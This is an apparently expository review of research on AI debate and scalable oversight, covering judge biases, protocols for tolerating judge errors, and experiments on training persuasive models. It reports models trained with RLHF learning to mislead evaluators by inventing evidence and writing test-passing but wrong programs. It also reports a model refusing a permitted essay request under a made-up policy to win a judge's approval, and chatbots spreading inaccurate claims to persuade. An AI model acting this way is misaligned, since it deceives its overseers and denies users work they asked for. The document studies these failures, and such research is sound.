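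Four of the models Bharadwaj and colleagues tested were reward models, which learn to predict people's choices, as would the stand-in judge that Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. In a sample of the data used to train these four, people had chosen the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, which gave the models a pattern to learn. On the rewritten pairs, having more of an exaggerated feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preference and at −0.12 with people's. A model trained to imitate human judges can therefore favor features that the people themselves do not.

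Confident tone, emotional language and fluency are harder to isolate, because making an argument sound more confident usually changes what it claims. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) suggests that a dominant tone and emotional language may partly explain why discussion among AI judges made their verdicts less robust, but it did not measure their effect.

An AI judge may also fail to check anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reviewed the reasoning behind mistaken verdicts and found that gpt-oss had tried to verify something in 35% of its errors in consultancy but in none of its errors in debate, where it treated the critic as another source to defer to. Switching from consultancy to debate left 92% of its verdicts unchanged and cut its error by only 1.2 percentage points. A Qwen3.5 judge more often used the critic's opening to decide what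 to check, and its error fell by 7.4 points.

### Testing judges against skilled debaters

Most of these experiments did not train the writer of the arguments against the particular judge. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that the results that matter are those for judges facing debaters who have learned to win. They describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who drops her biases when someone points them out could end up less biased than she began, but one who welcomes arguments that flatter her biases would train debaters to supply more of them. They suspect that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, though they call this only an intuition and note that the threshold could differ from question to question.

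Language models in 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed experiments in which people played both debaters and the judge. The experiments would test whether the winning strategy was honest, which is harder to determine than whether honest debaters usually win. Most people have had little practice at building a consistent false case, so an honest debater may win only because the opponent lies badly. A human liar may also be given away by tone of voice or slow answers, whereas a trained model might not. Irving and Askell therefore wanted experimenters to train or select strong debaters before measuring the judge, and to repeat this whenever they changed the task.

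They also tried some informal debates between experts in theoretical computer science, with lay judges. In one, even the layperson who had been present throughout sided with the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question. The honest debater didn't know what the judge was thinking, so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could interrupt and ask questions, and all the judges identified the honest side. Two debates are very little evidence, but the first shows how an honest expert can lose because of a misunderstanding that would have been easy to correct.

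Irving and Askell mainly asked psychologists and other social scientists to study which people judge well, whether skill in one subject carries over to another, and whether calm or emotional debates are easier to judge. A lot of this work is still to be done, and *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues including Irving, calls the human judgments used in alignment "strikingly under-examined".

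### The questions debaters bring about

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) explains why a judge who does well in every available test may still be unsafe. He distinguishes between the questions people normally receive and those that reach the judge once trained debaters are playing well. The two can be very different because the debaters choose where the argument goes. In the holiday example, the judge ends up deciding about expedited passports because Alice and Bob took the argument there.

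Suppose the judge is always wrong on a particular 1% of ordinary questions and always right on the rest. She would score about 99% on a test of ordinary questions. But if the debaters draw half their questions from that 1%, she is wrong half the time, even though her abilities haven't changed.

For instance, a judge may read most medical evidence well but misunderstand what a positive test means when a disease is rare. Suppose a test gives the right result 90% of the time, and one person in 1,000 has the disease. Among 1,000 people, the test will produce about one true positive and 100 false ones, so a person who tests positive has less than a 1% chance of being ill. A judge who thinks the chance is 90% can be led to a wrong conclusion about any policy that depends on this number. An honest debater can explain the arithmetic, which corrects the error if the judge follows it. But if she reliably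 finds the explanation less convincing than the mistake, a dishonest debater has a reason to steer every debate about screening toward this calculation.

Ordinary testing is also likely to miss a small blind spot. If the blind spot covers one question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 ordinary questions has about a 90% chance of missing it. Training may run for many more debates than that, so a debater may well find the blind spot.

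Training does not have to lead to exploitation, because the honest debater gains by steering the debate away from the judge's weak points. The outcome depends partly on which side the rules let choose the subject. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on oversight, Voudouris (2026) still describes debate as vulnerable to such exploitation and proposes juries. Juries help only if their members do not share blind spots.

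### Letting the critic overrule the judge

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input among the conditions for debate to work. In his post, Irving looks for a protocol that can tolerate some bad input. He treats a debate as a shortcut through a huge tree of questions, with a human judge answering the small ones at the ends of the branches. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of these small questions, and that no one knows which ones. This fraction has to be defined over some distribution of questions, which Irving calls μ.

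The protocol gives the critic a limited power to overrule the judge:

1. Alice, the proposer, argues that a statement is true. Bob, the critic, tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions as ones on which he rejects the judge's answer.
3. The rule may mark no more than a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
4. When the debate reaches a marked question, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes, true or false.
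5. On all other questions, the judge's answer stands.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every possible set of errors of size ε. The judge's real mistakes are one of those sets, so if Alice makes a false claim that depends on them, Bob can mark exactly the questions the judge gets wrong and put in the right answers.

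Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 100 answers. He can defeat any argument that depends on a single answer, even if that answer is correct. But if Alice's claim holds whenever most of 201 separate questions support it, and all of them do, Bob can reverse 100 of the answers and she still wins by 101 to 100. As with the rule Li and colleagues propose, a true claim loses if the only arguments for it are fragile.

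Irving calls his protocol misleading as stated because he does not specify μ. If μ covers the questions people normally face, trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up a tiny part of it. People who are right about nearly everything in μ could then be wrong about nearly everything in the debate. If those strange questions fit within ε, Bob could overwrite all of them. This would stop Alice from exploiting the judge's errors, but it would also stop her from winning with a true argument that relied on such questions. If μ instead covers the questions that arise in debates, developers can observe it by watching the trained debaters, but they still have to assume that the judge answers nearly all of those questions correctly.

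Bob also could never write out his rule, because it covers too many possible questions. Irving proposes freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the main question is known but before the debate begins. Anyone can then ask Cliff whether Bob rejects the judge's answer to a question. Cliff returns to the same frozen state each time, so he cannot adjust his decisions as the debate develops. Developers sample questions from μ to check that he does not reject too many answers. However, Cliff must work out in advance which of the judge's answers could matter, and Irving says this could be very hard. Irving considers building up the rule during the debate, but does not know how to do this when different branches ask overlapping questions.

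The result about perfect play also assumes unlimited debaters. Real debaters could protect only against sets of errors they could describe efficiently. Irving suspects some useful guarantee would survive this restriction but says he is not confident.

### Who decides how many errors to allow?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI safety, raised two objections in the comments. The first was about how to choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but many of the questions debate is meant for have no ground truth to compare the judge's answers with.

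Dai's second objection uses the halting problem, the question of whether a computer program will stop or run forever. No general method can answer this for every program. Dai imagines replacing the human judge with an oracle that always answers correctly, and a debate about whether one particular program stops. If μ gives equal weight to all programs, those relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can overwrite every useful answer. Even with a perfect oracle, Alice then loses unless she can prove her claim without it. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and asked whether Bob gets to choose his rule after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

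The analogy is most damaging for claims that rest on only a few of the judge's answers. A claim supported by many separate answers, like the one with 201 questions, is safer. But Dai also asked how to tell which questions have arguments with that kind of support, and Irving replied only about the choice of ε.

Irving suggested two approaches. In some cases, developers could spend more to get more accurate answers, for example from teams of experts with plenty of time, and check the judge's answers against them. This would give some idea of ε if they also knew μ, which he said was hard, but it would not reveal mistakes that the experts share with the judge. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving said this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε at which the system can still do useful work, but the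 judge's true error rate may be higher. If the system can't do the work with ε above 1% and the judge's error rate is 2%, the guarantee no longer applies.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought the model of human error was too simple. People make more mistakes when tired, rushed or stressed, and manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction. The detective experiment is a small example, since different presentations of the same story facts led to different verdicts. To capture this, Irving's model would have to treat each way of presenting a question as a separate question. Developers would then need to know how often the judge errs on presentations that trained debaters have not yet invented.

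## What happens when a model is trained to persuade without an opponent?

An opponent is worth adding to training only if the model would turn out worse without one. In Zhou's experiment, a model trained alone won more approval from an AI judge, but its accuracy did not change. Other researchers have looked for the same pattern with human evaluators, stronger AI judges and the general public.

### Human evaluators

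In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers trained the models on substitutes for human verdicts. For the stories, they tried a task-specific reward model, which imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and a general one, which had learned from people's preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded programs for passing the problem's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually check programs with a few simple tests.

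Thirty-five experienced readers then judged the model's answers to story questions, with three minutes for each question, and ten engineering and computer science students judged its programs, with ten minutes for each. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether they were judging the model from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
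|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. With the general reward, it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that cites the result. Evaluators who faced the model trained on the task-specific reward did worse on the story questions than a coin toss, which would be wrong half the time. They used the full three minutes both before and after training, so they hadn't become careless.

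The model invented evidence for its answers both before and after training, but evaluators found the later inventions more convincing. Its arguments also stopped contradicting themselves. After training, the model's programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One of them passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program.

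As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward, not from RL itself.

### A dispute about the evidence

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work but ended up criticising it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the training code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, and in roughly 86–88% of cases the remaining text had too little information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. When the researchers repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The model could not become more accurate, so it could raise its reward only by sounding better.

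They then gave both the model and the general reward model the full text, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

Missing text alone can't account for the original result. When they kept the newer model but cut the text off again, accuracy stayed near chance, but they no longer saw reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down. This definition is narrow. It excludes cases where reward rises while accuracy stays flat, even though the model is still gaining approval by some means other than being right. They tested one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. They suspect that cut-off text distorted the programming experiment too, but would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

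The original researchers said that cutting off long inputs is common practice, in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text, as earlier debate experiments on the same stories had done. Chandna and colleagues answer that the judges in one of those experiments had other information to judge from. A reader of the exchange objected that the original paper had presented its setup as ordinary RLHF, and that later papers had cited it as such.

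The original story experiment didn't give the full text to either the model or its judge, and the corrected one gave it to both. Neither experiment tested what happens when only the model has read the story, which is closer to the situation debate is meant for. The original is good evidence that training will reward persuasion when the model can't work out the right answer, but poor evidence of how large the effect is in ordinary training.

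Two other papers support the same conclusion, and neither depends on this dispute. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80% of its responses got the top satisfaction rating, but in a marketplace setting it used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) is closer to training a consultant. It used 1,121 persuasion games in which a model chooses items from a fixed set of evidence to change a listener's belief. Rewarding the model only for the change in belief made several kinds of misleading strategy much more common. However, an AI model counted these strategies, so the counts may contain mistakes.

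### When a stronger judge is fooled too

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more careful AI judge would solve the problem. They compared judges that think in writing before giving a score with judges that give a score straight away. Both kinds were small Qwen3 models trained to reproduce the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The reasoning judges also learned to imitate its written reasoning. The researchers then used each judge's scores, from 0 to 9, to train three other small models on ordinary user requests. Such requests have no answer key, so gpt-oss-120b served as the "gold standard" for the final evaluation.

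Nearly every model ended up with close to the maximum score from its own judge. When models were trained with a judge that did not reason, the scores gpt-oss-120b gave them eventually fell, so they had learned to exploit their judge. A larger judge only delayed this. When models were trained with a reasoning judge, their scores from gpt-oss-120b kept rising, and rose steeply after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

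One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The trained Llama-3.1-8B model refused, claiming that platform policy forbade writing text. It marked the response as finished, added a note praising the refusal as correct, and made up a policy that banned exactly this request. The researchers checked about 100 answers and found the same trick in all of them. gpt-oss-120b rated these answers highly, even though they were useless.

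The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, an unrelated judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this small model's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the model above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen models in the study scored lower, so training does not always produce such an effective exploit.

Testing the judges beforehand would not have predicted these results. The table shows how closely five judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers (100 is perfect agreement) and how gpt-oss-120b's scores changed once models trained on each judge.

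| Judge | Agreement beforehand | gpt-oss-120b's scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking guide for each request | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating gpt-oss-120b | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitating gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitating gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement led to low scores, and the one with the lowest led to high scores. Scores were instead higher when the judge had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b. One plausible reason is that a judge that learns gpt-oss-120b's way of reasoning also picks up its blind spots, so a model that learns to fool the small judge can also fool the large one. That would not explain why the trick worked on GPT-4.1.

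If the researchers had looked only at the scores, they would have concluded that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. A stronger AI judge therefore can't substitute for ground truth in debate experiments.

Warning gpt-oss-120b did not help either. Its instructions already contained rules against manipulative answers, and several rewrites of the instructions to target this trick failed. An opponent could object more specifically that the policy does not exist and the user got no essay, but Liu, Yu and colleagues did not test whether that would have changed the verdict.

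### Persuasion and accuracy in public debate

The largest experiments on persuasive AI concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that in a control group. They also used an AI fact-checker, validated against professional fact-checkers, to assess 466,769 claims the models made.

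In one method of training for persuasion, researchers built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift the listener's opinion. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. For open-source models, this added 2.3 percentage points to the shift in opinion and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. A second method, training models to copy earlier persuasive conversations, made claims 4.9 points more accurate but had no clear effect on persuasion.

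Instructions could reduce accuracy much more for a similar gain in persuasion. Telling a chatbot to argue with facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, adding 2.3 points over a plain instruction to persuade. However, 62% of claims by one version of GPT-4o were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others. Under the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, a chatbot averaged 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% across all conditions. Listeners in the most persuasive conditions therefore heard between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, but also about three times as many accurate ones.

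The falsehoods themselves may not have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. Training apparently rewarded models for making more claims, and accuracy fell as a side effect. This matters for debate training because a model can become less truthful even when lying brings no advantage, if the reward doesn't penalise mistakes.

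Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared leading AI models with skilled people. The models were told to persuade with information but had no special training for it. The experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1). After coaching, which included practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

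The AI's advantage over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points when the researchers made it write messages of human length at human speed. Normally it sent about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. A separate experiment measured how much people donated to Save the Children from a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

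Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The proportion of inaccurate claims a speaker made barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up.

### From one speaker to two

These experiments provide only limited evidence about a debate judge. The issues were matters of opinion, so a shift in someone's view was not necessarily a mistake. Nobody paid the listeners to reach a correct verdict. The AI's advantage over people came largely from making more claims, and this might cancel out in self-play, where both debaters can write equally fast.

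How persuasive a model appears also depends on what researchers measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the approaches that changed attitudes most differed from those that changed behaviour most, and that supplying information helped only with attitudes. A judge's verdict is probably closer to a stated attitude than to an action such as signing a petition. The judge also gives it immediately, when persuasion is strongest. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months, but a training reward would be based on the initial effect.

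The finding that applies most directly to debate is that listeners could not pick out inaccurate claims on their own. The opponent has to find the errors and convince the judge that they are errors. An opponent with 37 claims to check and equal speaking time could answer only some of them properly, and the judge would still have to decide whom to believe.

Training without an opponent has mostly had bad results so far. Kenton and colleagues report that their model trained without a critic quickly learned to hack the judge.

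Adding an opponent could slow the decline in the judge's discrimination, the gap between how often she accepts right and wrong answers, or it could prevent the decline altogether. A short experiment might not distinguish the two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that discrimination starts at 0.70 and falls every 100 training steps by 0.10 without an opponent but by only 0.02 with one. After 500 steps it is 0.20 without an opponent and 0.60 with one, and debate looks like a success. But if the decline with an opponent continues at the same rate, discrimination reaches zero after 3,500 steps, and the opponent has only delayed the loss. Discrimination could instead hold steady or rise as both debaters improve, because the critic's skill at exposing falsehoods grows faster than the proposer's skill at defending them. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024),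 Khan and colleagues made both consultants and debaters more persuasive, which allows a first test of whether an opponent reverses the effect or merely slows it.

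## Do judges decide better as debaters get better at winning?

The first careful tests used people as debaters. Parrish and colleagues ran two of these tests in 2022 using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Judges had 90 seconds with the text and also read arguments for competing answers. The arguments did not make them significantly more accurate, whether or not the debaters could reply to each other.

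A year later, Michael and colleagues got a positive result with the same dataset. Their judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (*p* = 0.04). Several differences in design may explain the change. These judges saw only short extracts of the story that the debaters quoted, so they had to rely on the debate. They could also ask questions and decide when to stop, so a debater who lied always risked another round of criticism. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can tell from the two sets of results which difference mattered.

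Michael and colleagues also ran the experiment with the language model GPT-4 in place of the human experts, which gives a first comparison between weaker and stronger debaters.

| Judge accuracy | GPT-4 argues | People argue |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 78% | 84% |
| Consultancy | 80% | 74% |

Michael and colleagues took this as a sign that more skilled arguers make judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. But the results for GPT-4 did not differ significantly from either human result. GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges. When it argued for the wrong answer in a consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 60% for dishonest human consultants. When it argued for the right answer, judges were right only 74% of the time.

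### Selecting the most persuasive arguments

To test the trend properly, researchers needed debaters of many strengths. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) produced them by best-of-N sampling in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. A model writes N versions of an argument, and the debater uses the one that a second model picks as most likely to convince a judge. This takes much less compute than training because the debater's underlying model does not change.

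The debates were again about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In each of three rounds, each debater could write up to 150 words and a consultant up to 300, so the judge read about as much either way. A tool marked quotations that matched the story exactly, and judges did worse without it. The strongest debater was GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 selection.

| Judge accuracy | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
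|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time, and an AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore closed around three-fifths of that gap for the AI judge, and consultancy about an eighth.

Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so each pair of debaters argued every question twice, swapping sides. The researchers turned the win rates into Elo ratings, in which the probability that debater 1 beats debater 2 is

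1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

where E₁ and E₂ are their ratings. A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time. Nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate a win rate, so developers could use it to improve debaters on questions they cannot check.

Each of the 20 debaters also received one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. When two copies of the same model debate, their general skill cancels out, so the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between these two ratings. The judge would be right 57% of the time if the rating for correct answers were 50 points higher, and 76% of the time if it were 200 points higher. More persuasive debaters therefore help the judge only if they improve more at defending right answers than wrong ones.

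In this experiment, judges decided better as debaters got better at winning. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and the gap was larger for more persuasive debaters. On a separate set of questions, the judge's accuracy in debates between copies of the same debater rose with that debater's overall rating. The trend also appeared with other AI judges. The 88% accuracy for human judges comes from debates by the strongest debater, so the main evidence for the trend comes from AI judges.

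As selection made consultants more persuasive, however, the judge became less accurate, because consultants arguing for wrong answers improved more than those arguing for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers and so had more room to improve on wrong ones.

Part of this decline is arithmetic. Half the consultants argue for the wrong answer, so a judge who agrees with 90% of consultants can be right at most 60% of the time, and one who always agrees is right exactly half the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports that the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. In a debate between two copies of a model, one side must lose, so greater persuasiveness doesn't force accuracy down. The contrast between debate and consultancy therefore partly reflects the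 judge's tendency to agree with almost any strong consultant who argues unopposed.

Khan and colleagues also noticed that their models often conceded when told to defend the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by choosing plausible wrong answers and rewriting the instructions, but the models had still been through training that encourages honesty. Some of the advantage of defending the right answer may exist because that training made the models worse at defending wrong ones. Debate training would reward them for defending wrong answers more persuasively.

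### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A judge who has not read the story lacks facts that a debater can supply with a single quotation. More of the story usually supports the correct answer, so the debater defending it benefits when both sides quote more. This advantage could disappear if the judge already has all the information but can't work out what follows from it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested this in 2024 by extending the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On reading comprehension with hidden text, their results were similar to Khan and colleagues'. On tasks where a weaker judge could see the whole problem, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy, or none. So some of the benefit in the earlier experiments probably came from finding evidence for the judge rather than helping her reason about it.

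Both situations will arise if people use debate to supervise more capable systems. Such a system may know facts that its judge doesn't, and may reason in ways that the judge can't check against a quotation. Khan and colleagues point out that a model may also rely on knowledge from training for which it can't cite a source.

### From selection to training

In a research update for Anthropic in autumn 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan had already reported results from training debaters with reinforcement learning. Two copies of the language model Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a story hidden from the judge, without seeing the other's argument. Training rewarded the winning argument and penalised the losing one, by amounts that depended on how strongly the judge preferred the winner. The debaters became more persuasive, and best-of-N selection added to the gain, but the judge's accuracy showed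 no strong trend as they improved. Radhakrishnan thought this was probably because models at the time had limited ability. When the researchers also trained the judge, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael found a positive trend the following year. They began with a small model, Llama 3 8B, and taught it to imitate transcripts of earlier debates. They then used a form of preference training called direct preference optimization:

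1. The model writes two alternative speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate.
2. Each version of the debate continues to the end against a copy of the model.
3. The judge's final confidence in that side becomes the speech's score.
4. Training makes the higher-scoring speech more likely, and by more when the scores are further apart.

The fully trained debater won 82.5% of the time against the version that had only imitated transcripts. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the trained debaters (*p* < 10⁻⁶), although neither their rewards nor the rest of their training used the correct answers. The researchers had already adjusted the judge using human verdicts so that it would not be overly agreeable. With this judge, training made consultants more convincing but had no clear effect on accuracy, whereas selection had reduced accuracy in the experiment by Khan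 and colleagues.

Arnesen and colleagues then tried to work out why debate did better, using two variants of consultancy. In double consultancy, the judge reads speeches by two consultants who argue for opposite answers but never see each other's speeches. In ensembled consultancy, she judges the two consultants separately, and the researchers average the results.

| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
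| Single consultancy | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 75% |
| Debate | 77% |

Most of the 9-point advantage over single consultancy came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. At most 2 points came from letting the debaters respond to each other, and some of that may instead come from differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. Either the debaters did not refute each other well, or the judge made little use of their refutations. The trend is encouraging, but it gives little support to the idea that debate works because lying is harder than refuting a lie.

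The debaters still learned something useful. After training, their speeches contained 96% more quoted words. The consultants quoted 70% less and mostly repeated themselves, though their results varied so much that this drop was barely significant. The debaters' tactics also worked on another judge, an unadjusted GPT-4o. Debaters' win rates with it and with the training judge correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned more about the training judge's quirks.

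It is unclear why Radhakrishnan didn't find the same trend. His debaters could not see each other's arguments, but the result for double consultancy suggests that this makes little difference. The experiments also used different models, judges, questions and training methods. A gain of 4 points is small enough that another experiment could easily miss it.

### What a critic adds in 2026

The 2026 experiments mostly used a proposer and a critic, on problems that the judge could see in full. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models, none of them trained to win, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, puzzles in which the solver must infer the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer.

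The researchers scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages an F1 score for correct answers and one for incorrect answers. The F1 score for correct answers combines the share of the judge's "correct" verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers the judge identifies. The score for incorrect answers is calculated the same way, so a judge gains little by always giving the same verdict. The last column of the table shows the share of the judge's right verdicts for which it did some checking of its own.

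| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
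| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better or only trivially better at this, even though the debater was better at solving the problems. The judges in those two pairs also checked less once they had a critic. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic classifies answers better than the judge does and the judge treats the criticism as a claim to verify.

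Five pairs are too few to establish this as a general rule. The two conditions always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either alone would be enough. The type of task may also matter, since both puzzle pairs benefited but only one of the three coding pairs did.

Where debate helped, it reduced wrongful acceptances by 7 to 10 points without much change in wrongful rejections. The judges' scores came within 3 points of the critic's, so the judges had largely adopted the critic's view. That works well when the critic's goal is accuracy, but the experiment doesn't show whether these judges would resist a critic trained to win rejections.

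Arcadia Alignment examined what happens when both sides get better at winning. It used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to propose and criticise solutions to programming problems, grid puzzles and theorems that needed a formal proof in the programming language Lean. There were 28 problems, all with known or checkable answers. For each problem, the procedure was:

1. The proposer writes 50 solutions, and the critic writes 50 critiques of each.
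2. A weaker judge reads each solution with each critique and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. Critic selection favours the critiques that lower this probability most.
4. Proposer selection then favours the solutions that keep the highest probability despite those critiques.
5. The researchers check how often the selected solutions are actually correct.

The last step is the main difference from earlier work. Khan and colleagues measured whether the judge chose correctly between two given answers, while Arcadia Alignment measured whether pressure to win improved the proposer's own answers. Arcadia Alignment also selected arguments in response to real opposing arguments, whereas Khan and colleagues used a placeholder for the opponent's turn.

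Without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. On the programming problems, it raised the judge's approval but made the solutions less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this. But also selecting the critic's most damaging critiques made almost no difference to accuracy in any of the three areas. Arcadia Alignment calls this result inconclusive. The problems may have been too easy for a better critic to matter, and the estimates became noisier as selection became stricter.

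The effect of critic selection also varied between problems. It helped on five of the ten programming problems, which Arcadia Alignment attributes to stronger critiques that included a worked counterexample, an input on which the program gives the wrong answer. On another problem, even the best critique contained no working counterexample, and selection made the result worse.

One of the published counterexamples is less reassuring than it appears, because the critique that led the judge to the right verdict contained a miscalculation. The proposer had guessed an incorrect formula for the average number of steps in a random walk. In the simplest case that exposes the mistake, a walker starts in the middle of a line of three points and must visit both ends. The first step reaches one end and the second returns to the middle. From there, the walker reaches the other end on the next step half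 the time and otherwise takes two steps to return to the middle, so it needs three more steps on average, or five in total. The proposer's formula gives six. A weaker critique miscalculated the true answer as six and concluded that the formula worked in this case, and the judge put the probability that the program was correct at 0.59. The stronger critique miscalculated the true answer as four and declared the formula wrong, and the probability fell to zero. Selection favoured one miscalculation over the other because it looked like a refutation, and it could favour a false counterexample to a correct program for the same reason.

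A follow-up comment on the post offers another explanation for the small effect of critic selection. Extra critiques can help by averaging out noise in the judge's score or by providing a harsher attack. Averaging over ordinary critiques had a large effect, while choosing the harshest one added very little, except on programming problems where the proposer could also reply. If this holds more widely, several honest attempts at criticism may help the judge more than one critic that is good at winning.

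### What selection cannot reveal about training

Best-of-N is a stand-in for training because both favour whatever the judge rewards. Arcadia Alignment argues that its version applies enough selection pressure to be informative, since win rates moved by more than 20 points and some of the judge's weaknesses showed. It regards success under best-of-N as necessary but not sufficient for success in training.

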